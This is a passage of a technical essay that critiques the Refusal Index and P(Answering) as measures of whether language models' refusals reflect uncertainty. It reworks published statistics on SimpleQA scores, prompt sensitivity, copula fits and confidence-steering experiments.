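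Their description of the code also defines the first input incorrectly, as accuracy on attempted questions. The code divides this input by the share of questions attempted, so the input should be right answers as a share of all questions. In the example, the correct input is 0.32. Following the description and entering 320/600 = 0.53 would give an index of about 1.00 instead of 0.51.

### Why a perfect ranking can score 0.48

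The two-pass estimate can be far below the correlation in the definition because a single reply is partly random. For example, a model's probability of refusing each question might equal its probability of being wrong, with these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two rankings would then be identical, so by definition the index should be 1.

In the two passes, however, a question with a probability of $p$ is both refused and wrong only with probability $p^2$, since the refusal and the forced answer are separate draws. The average of $p^2$ over all the questions is 1/3. Half the questions are refused and half are wrong, and for this case *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009) supplies a simple formula:

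$$P(\text{refused and wrong}) = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

Setting this to 1/3 gives $\rho = 0.5$ and an index of 0.48. Adding questions doesn't reduce the shortfall, because it isn't sampling error. Drawing many replies per question, both with refusals allowed and with answers forced, would bring the correlation close to 1.

The shortfall is smaller for models whose replies vary less, but nobody has measured it for the models Pan and colleagues tested. Pan and colleagues describe those models' scores as far from perfect and mark the index as an unbiased measure. But a score of 0.5 could come from a model that is mediocre at identifying which questions it can answer correctly, or from one that is excellent at this but decides partly by chance whether to answer. P(Answering) could help distinguish the two cases because it shows how often the model's decision changes from one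 try to the next.

### Scores on SimpleQA

Pan and colleagues report the index for 16 entries, counting Qwen3-32B twice, with and without reasoning. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier. A selection, with 95% intervals:

| Model | Refused | Accuracy on attempts | Refusal Index | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 58% | 0.52 | 0.45 to 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 93% | 37% | 0.52 | 0.41 to 0.63 |
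| Qwen2.5-72B | 74% | 20% | 0.49 | 0.45 to 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 50% | 32% | 0.42 | 0.36 to 0.49 |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 68% | 12% | 0.34 | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 36% | 0.28 | 0.19 to 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16% | 6% | 0.25 | −0.07 to 0.19 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 71% | 17% | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41% | 14% | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.20 |

These values are easier to interpret as accuracy on the questions a model refused. Under the normal model, Claude Sonnet 4's index implies that its forced answers to refused questions were right about 20% of the time, compared with 58% on the questions it did not refuse. For GLM-4.5-Air the figures are about 11% and 17%, so its refusals were much less effective at separating questions it could answer correctly from those it couldn't.

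Gemma's estimate lies outside its own interval, so at least one of the printed numbers must be wrong or come from a different run. If the interval is right, the evidence is compatible with Gemma refusing at random.

Some intervals also suggest that not every model answered the full test of 4,326 questions. The interval for DeepSeek's refusal rate is 48% to 53%, and a width of about five points corresponds to roughly 1,500 questions. The full test would give a width of about three points.

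Pan and colleagues found that a model's family predicted its Refusal Index better than its size or accuracy did. The Claude models and most of the Qwen models scored higher than their accuracy would suggest, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models scored lower. Most families included only two or three models, so this pattern needs checking on newer models.

### Four prompts, one index

A score for how well a model chooses its refusals should not change just because a prompt makes the model more cautious. In the worked example, suppose a stricter prompt raises the number of refusals from 400 to 700 and the hidden scores stay the same. The normal model then predicts these results:

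| Refused | Right answers given | Accuracy on attempts | F-score | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 320 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 700 | 196 | 65% | 0.30 | 0.51 |

SimpleQA summarizes performance with the F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones. Here the F-score falls by a quarter, although the model's ability to pick out its errors hasn't changed.

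Pan and colleagues tested this with their four prompts on five models. For each score they calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across the four prompts divided by the mean. The averages over the five models were:

| Score | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|
| Weighted score (in their results, minus the share of wrong answers) | 0.47 |
| Refusal rate | 0.39 |
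| Accuracy on all questions | 0.31 |
| F-score | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on attempts | 0.19 |
| Refusal Index | 0.09 |

The Refusal Index paper describes the index as about 70% less variable than other metrics. That is true when the index is compared with the average of the weighted score, the F-score and accuracy on attempts. The index is about half as variable as accuracy on attempts alone.

The average also covers very different coefficients for individual models, such as 0.03 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.23 for Gemma 3 12B. A second measure is the change between extreme prompts relative to the mean. It averages only 0.07 for the index because increases for some models cancel decreases for others. If the signs are ignored, the average change is 0.18, still much smaller than the F-score's 0.54.

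Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, makes the same separation in another way. *AgentAbstain* (2026) applies it to AI agents that should carry out some tasks and decline others. The study uses the share of each kind of task that an agent declines to calculate $d'$, which measures how well the agent tells the two kinds apart, and a criterion $c$, which is higher when the agent leans more toward acting. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, $d'$ rose from 1.37 to 1.78 and $c$ from 0.13 to 0.47, so the newer model was both better at telling the tasks apart and more inclined to act. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, $c$ rose from 0.49 to 0.76, but $d'$ rose only slightly, from 1.27 to 1.32.

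In the worked example, if the model should decline the questions it gets wrong, $d'$ is 0.93 with 400 refusals and 0.92 with 700, while $c$ falls from 0.38 to −0.48. An evaluator could therefore use $d'$ instead of the index and get much the same result. Safety refusals seem to follow a similar pattern, according to the title of *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026).

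The index is less stable when the questions change as well. Pan and colleagues ranked the models in eight settings: SimpleQA with each of the four prompts, and four other sets of questions. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every setting gives the same order. W was 0.47 for the index and 0.90 for the F-score. They argue that the F-score mostly reflects accuracy, and that accurate models tend to stay accurate from one test to the next. After they controlled for accuracy and refusal rate, W was 0.49 for the index and 0.39 for the F-score. The index seems to measure something that the other scores miss, but one test probably won't settle which model has the best refusals.

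### Testing the normal model

The stability across prompts is also the best available evidence for the assumption that the hidden scores are normally distributed. A single table of refusals and errors can't test this assumption. According to *Robust Estimation of Polychoric Correlation* (2024), a model of this kind has as many parameters as the table has rows and columns together, minus one. A two-by-two table therefore takes three parameters (two thresholds and a correlation). Its four shares add up to 1, so only three can vary freely, and the model always fits perfectly. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) similarly notes that, once the two totals are known, the share of questions in both categories uniquely determines the correlation.

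A larger table makes it possible to test the normal assumption. *smartcor* (2026) describes a software package that does this with a five-by-five table. In that table 24 shares can vary freely and the model has nine parameters, which leaves 15 degrees of freedom for the test.

Pan and colleagues nevertheless compared the normal model with three alternatives on tables of two rows and two columns, one for each combination of 16 models and four prompts. The alternatives were other copulas, which are formulas for how two quantities vary together. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit:

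| Copula | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Gaussian (the normal model) | −1,832 |
| Student-t | −1,859 |
| Gumbel | −2,087 |
| Clayton | −2,200 |

The paper concludes that the Gaussian copula fits best. But any copula that can produce the observed overlap between refusals and errors will fit such a table exactly, so most of these fits should have tied. The clearest sign of a problem is that the Student-t copula fit worse than the Gaussian. It includes the Gaussian as a limiting case, so its best possible fit can't be worse. The differences must come from the fitting procedure or from tables that a copula can't represent, such as those with a negative relationship for the Gumbel copula. They are not evidence about whether the hidden scores are normal.

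A proper test would need no new replies. For each question, an evaluator could count how many of the four prompts led to a refusal and compare this count with whether the forced answer was right. The count runs from zero to four, so the resulting table has five rows and two columns, and nine of its ten shares can vary freely. The statistical model has six parameters, which leaves three degrees of freedom to test its fit.

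### The 85% agreement with P(Answering)

To validate the index, Pan and colleagues calculated the AUROC of P(Answering) on SimpleQA for each model, using 100 samples per question. They correlated these values with the index and several other scores that take less compute. The index had the strongest positive correlation, at 85%.

They tested 16 entries but don't state how many they used for this correlation. If they used all 16, and each counts as independent, a 95% interval runs from 0.61 to 0.95. If they used only the five models from the prompt test, it runs from −0.13 to 0.99. Models from the same family probably behave alike, so even the first interval is too narrow.

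The agreement is meaningful because the low-sample method could easily have failed. It uses one decision per question, while the baseline uses 100, and it relies on an assumption about hidden scores. Other metrics computed from the same replies agreed less well with the baseline.

However, both measures compare the model's refusals with whether its answers are right or wrong. A strong correlation between the two measures shows that the Refusal Index reproduces the one based on P(Answering), which takes more computation, but not that either measures self-knowledge. If a model refused questions because they contained unfamiliar names, and those questions also happened to be hard, both scores would be high.

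The labels could also have produced some of the agreement. Counting refusals as wrong would inflate AUROC most for models that refuse often, and the index also tends to be higher for those models. Across the 16 entries, the index's correlation with the refusal rate is 0.51, or 0.30 without the two Claude models.

A more direct check would apply the index's definition to a few models. For each question, an evaluator could draw 100 replies with refusals allowed and 100 forced answers. The evaluator could then rank the questions by refusal rate and by error rate, and compare the correlation between the two rankings with the two-pass index. This would also show how much chance variation between replies lowers the index.

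Testing whether refusals reflect confidence requires a measure of confidence that doesn't come from refusals. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* measured models' confidence from token probabilities on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, then asked the same questions with abstention allowed. The analysis accounted for each question's difficulty, topic and structure, to check whether the models were merely avoiding certain kinds of question. The same design could test whether refusals match confidence more closely in models with a higher Refusal Index.

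### Above 0.91 on one test, 0.34 on another

In Pan and colleagues' comparison with trained calibrators, Qwen3-32B had an AUROC above 0.91 for P(Answering), but its Refusal Index on SimpleQA was only 0.34. These results seem to conflict, because the index also measures ranking and an AUROC above 0.91 indicates very good ranking. Pan and colleagues present them as consistent, since P(Answering) revealed overconfidence and the index was moderate.

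The two scores use different scales, with chance at 0.5 for AUROC and at 0 for the index, but this explains only part of the gap. If half of a model's forced answers are right and P(Answering) follows the order of the hidden refusal scores, the normal model implies

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

An index of 0.34 then corresponds to an AUROC of 0.66, and an AUROC of 0.91 corresponds to an index of about 0.84. Chance variation between replies would narrow the difference, because it lowers the two-pass index more than it lowers an AUROC based on 100 samples.

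The choice of questions probably matters more. The AUROC comes from a mixed set of factual questions, while SimpleQA consists largely of obscure ones. If an evaluator adds 1,000 easy questions to the worked example and the model answers them all correctly, the index rises from 0.51 to 0.79, even though the model treats the original questions as before. The index rises because the easy questions are simple to tell apart from the hard ones, and AUROC would rise for the same reason.

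Pan and colleagues' results show how much the index depends on the test. Qwen3-32B scored 0.48 on questions drawn from Wikipedia and 0.60 on multiple-choice questions that came with a misleading text. It scored 0.27 when the supplied documents contradicted each other, and 0.24 when they didn't contain the answer. Its index is therefore comparable only with other models' scores on the same questions.

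Labels that count refusals as wrong could also have raised the AUROC. An evaluator could check this by calculating both scores on SimpleQA, using forced answers as the labels for each.

### When the index doesn't apply

Pan and colleagues acknowledge three limitations of the index. It requires a model that can follow instructions both to refuse and to answer, which rules out weaker models. It covers refusals due to missing knowledge and may not apply to safety refusals or non-factual tasks. It is also a weaker signal than accuracy, so it needs a larger test set to give stable values.

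The index also can't replace P(Answering) for individual questions. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025), a study of safety refusals, describes existing refusal metrics, including the Refusal Index, as mostly global or prompt-level, and points out that they don't measure whether a model would accept a close paraphrase of a request it refused. To find out which questions a model is unsure whether to answer, an evaluator still has to ask each question repeatedly.

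## Does refusing express uncertainty?

Counting refusals shows how often a model declines a question, but not why. Reading P(Answering) as a degree of confidence depends on four premises:

1. Refusal is an available reply. The model can decline under the prompt it has received.
2. The model declines when its internal confidence falls below some threshold. Internal confidence is any information inside the model that predicts whether its answer is right, even if the model never states it.
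3. Replies to the same question vary because the comparison with the threshold is noisy. The closer the model's confidence is to the threshold, the more its decisions vary.
4. Internal confidence is higher on questions that the model would get right.

If all four are true, the model answers most often where it is most likely to be right.

### Is refusal available?

A model that never declines has a P(Answering) of 1 regardless of its confidence, so the prompt has to make declining possible. Moon gave 500 factual questions to 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With no instruction about declining, they abstained on 4% of the questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 54%. The models were the same in both runs, so the low abstention rate without the added line is poor evidence that they were confident.

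Models sometimes rarely decline to answer even when they are given the option. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of multiple-choice questions that included an option to abstain, although the prompt urged caution. In a test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, the Claude and Gemini 3.1 models almost never refused, even though a quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Instead, they answered and stated low confidence. P(Answering) would be close to 1 for these models and would not reflect the uncertainty they stated.

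A defender of P(Answering) can accept all this and limit the claim to models and prompts that produce a reasonable number of refusals. An evaluator can easily check for this by including a few questions whose answers the model cannot know. If the model answers those every time, a P(Answering) of 1 on the other questions is not evidence that it is confident.

### A noisy threshold

The premises about the threshold and the noise fit into a simple formula. Let c be the model's confidence in its answer to a question and t its threshold for answering. On each try, a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ is added to c, and the model answers if the total is above t. If the errors follow a normal distribution, then

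$$P(\text{answer}) = \Phi\left(\frac{c-t}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Suppose that c is 0.7 and σ is 0.1. With a threshold of 0.6, P(Answering) is Φ(1) = 0.84. With a threshold of 0.8, it is Φ(−1) = 0.16. The model knows exactly as much as before and would still be right 70% of the time if it had to answer, but P(Answering) has fallen by more than two thirds.

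The table gives P(Answering) for five levels of confidence under different thresholds and amounts of noise:

| Confidence | t = 0.6, σ = 0.1 | t = 0.8, σ = 0.1 | t = 0.6, σ = 0.02 | t = 0.5, σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

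Changing the threshold does not change how P(Answering) ranks questions, because P(Answering) always rises with confidence. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that the Refusal Index, a measure of ranking, changes relatively little between prompts. Calibration does depend on the threshold, however. P(Answering) is close to the model's confidence only in the last column, which requires both a threshold of 0.5 and so much noise that the model declines one question in six even when it is 90% confident. A model that applied its threshold more consistently would be more useful, but its P(Answering) would be worse calibrated.

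When there is little noise, P(Answering) is close to 0 or 1 for nearly every question. If σ is 0.02 and t is 0.6, a model whose confidence is 0.7 declines about once in 3.5 million samples. P(Answering) is still higher in theory when its confidence is 0.9, but the difference is too small to detect with any practical number of samples. If a single token decides whether the model answers, and the noise comes only from sampling that token, σ is proportional to the temperature. Doubling the temperature would then double σ and spread out the values of P(Answering), but it could also make the rest of the reply worse.

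The ranking also depends on every question having the same threshold and the same noise. With σ at 0.1, a question with a confidence of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.6 has a P(Answering) of 0.84. A question with a higher confidence of 0.75 has a P(Answering) of only 0.31 if its topic makes the model more cautious and raises the threshold to 0.8. A prompt that moves the threshold equally for every question spoils only calibration, but anything that moves it for only some questions also spoils the ranking.

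### Evidence that low confidence causes refusals

The best evidence for a confidence threshold comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, in which Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested models in four phases:

1. The models answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten with four options each and no way to abstain. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and rescaled it, using 1,000 other questions, to match accuracy.
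2. The models answered the same questions with abstention as a fifth option.
3. The researchers changed one model's hidden states to raise or lower its confidence, and counted how often it abstained.
4. The prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0 to 100%.

In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, more often when its confidence had been low in the first phase. A 0.1 increase in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty, its topic or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4o was merely avoiding certain kinds of question.

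Kumaran and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would abstain half the time when its confidence was about 77%, and Gemma 3 27B when its confidence was about 38%. At 60% confidence, Gemma would usually answer and GPT-4o would usually abstain, so the same P(Answering) can correspond to very different levels of confidence in two models. The exact thresholds are uncertain. For GPT-4o, the published coefficients of a simpler fit, with confidence as the only predictor, give a threshold of 2.746/4.871, or 56%. The prompt also warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and this probably made the models more cautious.

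The third phase tested whether confidence causes the decision to answer or abstain. The researchers took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They subtracted the average hidden state of the second group from that of the first. On 500 other questions, they added this difference to Gemma's hidden states, which should raise its confidence, or subtracted it, which should lower its confidence. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these questions without intervention, 66.5% with the strongest subtraction, and 7.0% with the strongest addition.

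That is a large effect, but the researchers may have changed more than Gemma's confidence. They chose the two groups by the gap between Gemma's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so the difference between the groups could partly represent a general willingness to answer. A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real options, and 26% to a change in how confidence led to decisions. But almost any intervention that made Gemma abstain less would shift probability this way, so the analysis can't rule out a change in willingness.

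When the prompt stated a threshold, GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. According to Moon, it abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. A blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so it should have answered every question. With the same prompt, Gemma was not cautious enough, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and 13 produced abstention rates above 80% when the threshold was 100%.

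These results support the claim that a model declines when its confidence is low, at least for older models that choose from a list without reasoning first. They don't show the confidence threshold for other models or prompts, and P(Answering) can't be converted into a confidence without knowing that threshold.

### One added line

Moon's results are the clearest evidence of how much wording can change refusal rates. The prompts stated a scoring rule under which the models should abstain if their probability of being right was below a given threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the 12 model versions abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line about replying "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. Without the line, the rate fell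 by 5.5 points.

The line names the refusal reply and forbids any other text. Moon tested these separately at the 75% threshold. Asking only for a short reply lowered abstention to 9%, while a line that permitted "I don't know" and stated no threshold produced 55% abstention. Naming a way to refuse therefore seems to account for most of the increase.

Poor estimates of their own chances of being right don't fully explain the models' poor response to the stated threshold. In another test, the prompt supplied the probability that the model's answer was right, so the model only had to compare that number with the threshold. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46, but its abstention rate with the added line still rose by only 3.4 points between thresholds of 50% and 90%.

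Moon used greedy decoding for these comparisons and measured abstention across questions, not across repeated samples of one question. In a smaller test with five samples per question, average abstention differed from the greedy rate by less than five points, and the greedy decision matched the majority of the samples for 82% to 97% of questions, depending on the model. The added line would therefore probably lower average P(Answering) by about as much as it raised greedy abstention, although the smaller test did not include that line.

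In the noisy-threshold model, the line raises t. This means P(Answering) can't be read as a percentage, but it could still rank the questions in the same order, and Moon's data suggest that much of that order survived. With the line and a stated threshold of 75%, the models answered only 9% of the questions. When Moon made them answer every question, they were right on about 85% of that 9% and on 47% of the whole set. Selecting the same number of questions by the models' P(True) scores would have given an accuracy about two points higher than 85%, well within the margin of error. A defender can therefore say that the line made the models much more reluctant to answer but left them fairly good at choosing which questions to answer.

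The order is not completely reliable, however. On 40% of the questions, the final version of OLMo 3 made decisions that no fixed level of confidence could produce, such as declining at a threshold of 50% but answering at 90%. The average over all 12 versions was 13.5%. Changing the number in the prompt may have changed the model's confidence, or small changes in wording may have changed close decisions. In the second case, wording adds noise that repeated sampling with a single prompt can't average out. An evaluator could reduce this noise by dividing the samples among several prompts, for example 20 samples with each of five wordings, and could also report how much the results differ between them.

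### An "Unknown" option

Just listing refusal as an option can also make models refuse more often. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite logic problems in which a conclusion was either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and average accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. The researchers then removed the option and repeated the problems the models had answered with "Unknown". The models got about 66% of these right, compared with 50% for guessing.

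Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points, and one model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. In 40.6% of abstentions, the models' reasoning had already reached the correct conclusion, according to a classifier. Ling and colleagues conclude that training has taught models to imitate the surface pattern of abstention, and that an abstention therefore does not always indicate uncertainty.

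Their figures suggest that these abstentions still carried information. With the extra option, the models answered 65.5% of the problems and got 59.5% of all the problems right, an accuracy of about 91% on those they answered. That is much higher than the 66% they achieved on the problems they had declined. The models also abstained more often as problems required more steps. The extra option seems to have made them abstain far too often, but mostly on problems they found harder. In the noisy-threshold model, this again corresponds to a higher threshold.

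The finding may not apply to SimpleQA, because "Unknown" can be a correct answer to a logic problem. Both sets of problems come from collections in which the premises neither prove nor rule out some of the conclusions. A model that picks "Unknown" may be confidently claiming that a problem is of this kind. When the researchers asked the models to explain their abstentions, the models attributed 94.6% to 100% of them to the problem being unanswerable, not to their own inability. On four sets of ordinary multiple-choice questions, the same models chose "Unknown" at most 7.4% of the time, and adding that option had little effect on accuracy.

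### Refusals that don't concern knowledge

A model can be certain of an answer and still decline to give it. Several reasons for refusing have nothing to do with a gap in its knowledge:

| Reason | Example | Why refusal doesn't show ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | How to make a virus more infectious | The model may know the answer and withhold it |
| Copyright | The fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel | The model may have memorized the text |
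| False premise | The year in which a living author died | The model may be sure that the premise is false |
| Missing information | "When did she win it?" with no earlier conversation | The model may know the answer once it learns who "she" is |

A false premise can reverse the expected relationship between P(Answering) and confidence. If a question asks what year a living author died, the model should decline to name a year more often the more certain it is that the author is alive. A low P(Answering) would then indicate high confidence.

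For harmful requests, refusal frequency may be unrelated to knowledge. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found no significant correlation between how often models refused questions about hazardous knowledge across repeated samples and whether they chose the correct option in a multiple-choice version. Larsen's tests showed that such refusals also vary from sample to sample, so variation alone doesn't indicate that a model is unsure of the facts.

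*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that refusals due to missing knowledge and refusals for safety partly share a mechanism. This overlap makes it harder to set aside these other reasons for refusing. The researchers built 213 sets of four matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asked about something fictional or unsupported, another asked for something sensitive, and each of these had a similar but answerable counterpart. The researchers then measured how the hidden states of six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters differed between an answerable prompt and the matching prompt that the model refused.

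The changes for the two kinds of refusal pointed in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, reached 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model. A classifier trained to recognize safety refusals from hidden states also recognized knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals recognized safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above the chance level of 50%. The two kinds separated clearly only in the last layers, where knowledge refusals became associated with words about availability and safety refusals with words about law and privacy. Son and colleagues describe the model as first committing to a refusal and then specifying the grounds.

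If this account is right, training a model to be more careful about harmful requests could also make it decline more factual questions, and P(Answering) would fall even though the model knew as much as before. A question about an obscure person's birthday might also have a higher threshold than one about an obscure battle, because it touches on privacy. Thresholds that differ between questions would distort the ranking as well as the calibration.

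The study doesn't show how common such effects are on tests like SimpleQA. Its knowledge prompts were mostly about things that don't exist, whereas SimpleQA's questions are about real but obscure facts. The researchers also kept only sets in which all six models refused both of the prompts meant to be refused. This excluded borderline questions, where P(Answering) would be most informative.

A paired test separates these cases more reliably than asking a model why it refused, since the models in Ling and colleagues' study attributed nearly all of their abstentions to the problems. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses such a test with multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Each question appears once with the correct answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place, and eight models reply three times to each version. Abstaining is correct only when the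 right answer is missing. Comparing the two abstention rates shows how often a model abstains because the right answer is missing and how often it would have abstained anyway.

P(Answering) is therefore best used as an uncertainty estimate only for short, harmless questions with a single answer and no false premises. Even then, an evaluator should read a sample of the refusals to check whether the model refused for reasons other than lack of knowledge.

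### Does variation between samples reflect confidence?

The experiments on confidence and abstention mostly used greedy decoding, so they don't directly show that a model's decision to answer varies more between samples when its confidence is close to its threshold. GPT-4o's abstention rate in the second phase fell gradually as confidence rose. This could be because GPT-4o applied one threshold to all questions, but noisily, in which case repeated sampling would give many intermediate values of P(Answering). Or its threshold might have differed between questions but been applied consistently to each one. Repeated sampling would then give only values of 0 and 1, although the average across questions would look the same.

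The fourth phase provides more direct evidence. When the reply is a single token, the probability of the abstention option is the probability of refusing, so repeated sampling is unnecessary. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o's confidence in abstaining fell by 8.4 percentage points for every 20-point rise in its confidence from the first phase, and rose by 6.6 points for every 20-point rise in the stated threshold. The noisy-threshold model predicts the direction of both effects.

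These probabilities probably overstate the variation an evaluator would see at a temperature of 1. To make GPT-4o's confidence match its accuracy, the researchers had to divide its logits by 4.1. If they also divided the abstention option's logit by 4.1, these probabilities correspond to sampling at a temperature of 4.1. At a temperature of 1, more of them would be close to 0 or 1.

Repeated samples from other models also suggest limited noise in whether a model abstains. Ling and colleagues took the logic problems on which a model had abstained and asked each one three more times. The model abstained all three times on 66.1% of them, compared with the 8.2% expected if every problem had the same chance of abstention. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased abstention by at most 7.4 points. P(Answering) would often be at or near 0 for these problems, so it would be of little use for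 identifying which were hardest for the model. In Moon's sampling test, by contrast, OLMo 3's decisions varied on more than half of the questions.

It is easy to test on free-text questions whether variation in a model's decisions to answer or refuse reflects its confidence. An evaluator could measure the model's confidence in its forced answers from token probabilities, then draw 100 replies to each question with refusals allowed. If the variation reflects confidence, the model's confidence on questions it sometimes refuses should fall between its confidence on those it always answers and those it always refuses. If mixed decisions are equally common at every level of confidence, the variation has some other cause. Until someone runs such a test, it is plausible but not established that intermediate values of P(Answering) measure intermediate confidence.

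### Does confidence track correctness?

Even if confidence fully determines refusals, P(Answering) is only as good a guide to errors as the confidence behind it. The published figures allow a rough comparison of accuracy on the questions that models answered and those that they refused:

| Test | Accuracy on answered questions | Accuracy on refused questions when forced to answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA with four options | 69% | About 60% |
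| Three models, true-or-false logic problems | About 91% | About 66% |
| Twelve small open models, with the "I abstain" line | About 85% | About 43% |

The GPT-4o figure for refused questions assumes that the model would have given the same answers in both phases. It got 637 of the 1,000 questions right when it had to answer, and 300 right when it could abstain. Under this assumption, the other 337 were among the 566 questions it declined, so it would have got 60% of those right. The assumption is only roughly true, because the option it chose at first was still the most likely one in only 82% of cases.

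GPT-4o declined 53% of the questions it had answered correctly and 63% of those it had got wrong, so its refusals were weak evidence of error. If it made the same decision on a question in every sample, the AUROC of P(Answering) would be only about 0.55. Even so, confidence was the main influence on refusals that the researchers identified.

Some of this weakness probably comes from the confidence itself. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.62 for Gemma's confidence in one analysis and 0.81 in another, so the two figures may measure different things. The researchers also looked in Gemma's hidden states for information about correctness that its measured confidence had missed, but what they found did not help predict its abstentions. Gemma's abstentions seem to have depended on its confidence, not on any separate information about whether it was right. A model that is confident in a wrong answer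 will therefore keep giving it, and 100 samples will produce a P(Answering) of 1.

How well refusals identify the questions a model would get wrong varies too much between models and tests to assume in advance. An evaluator therefore needs to check this on each new test by making the model answer questions it would otherwise refuse.
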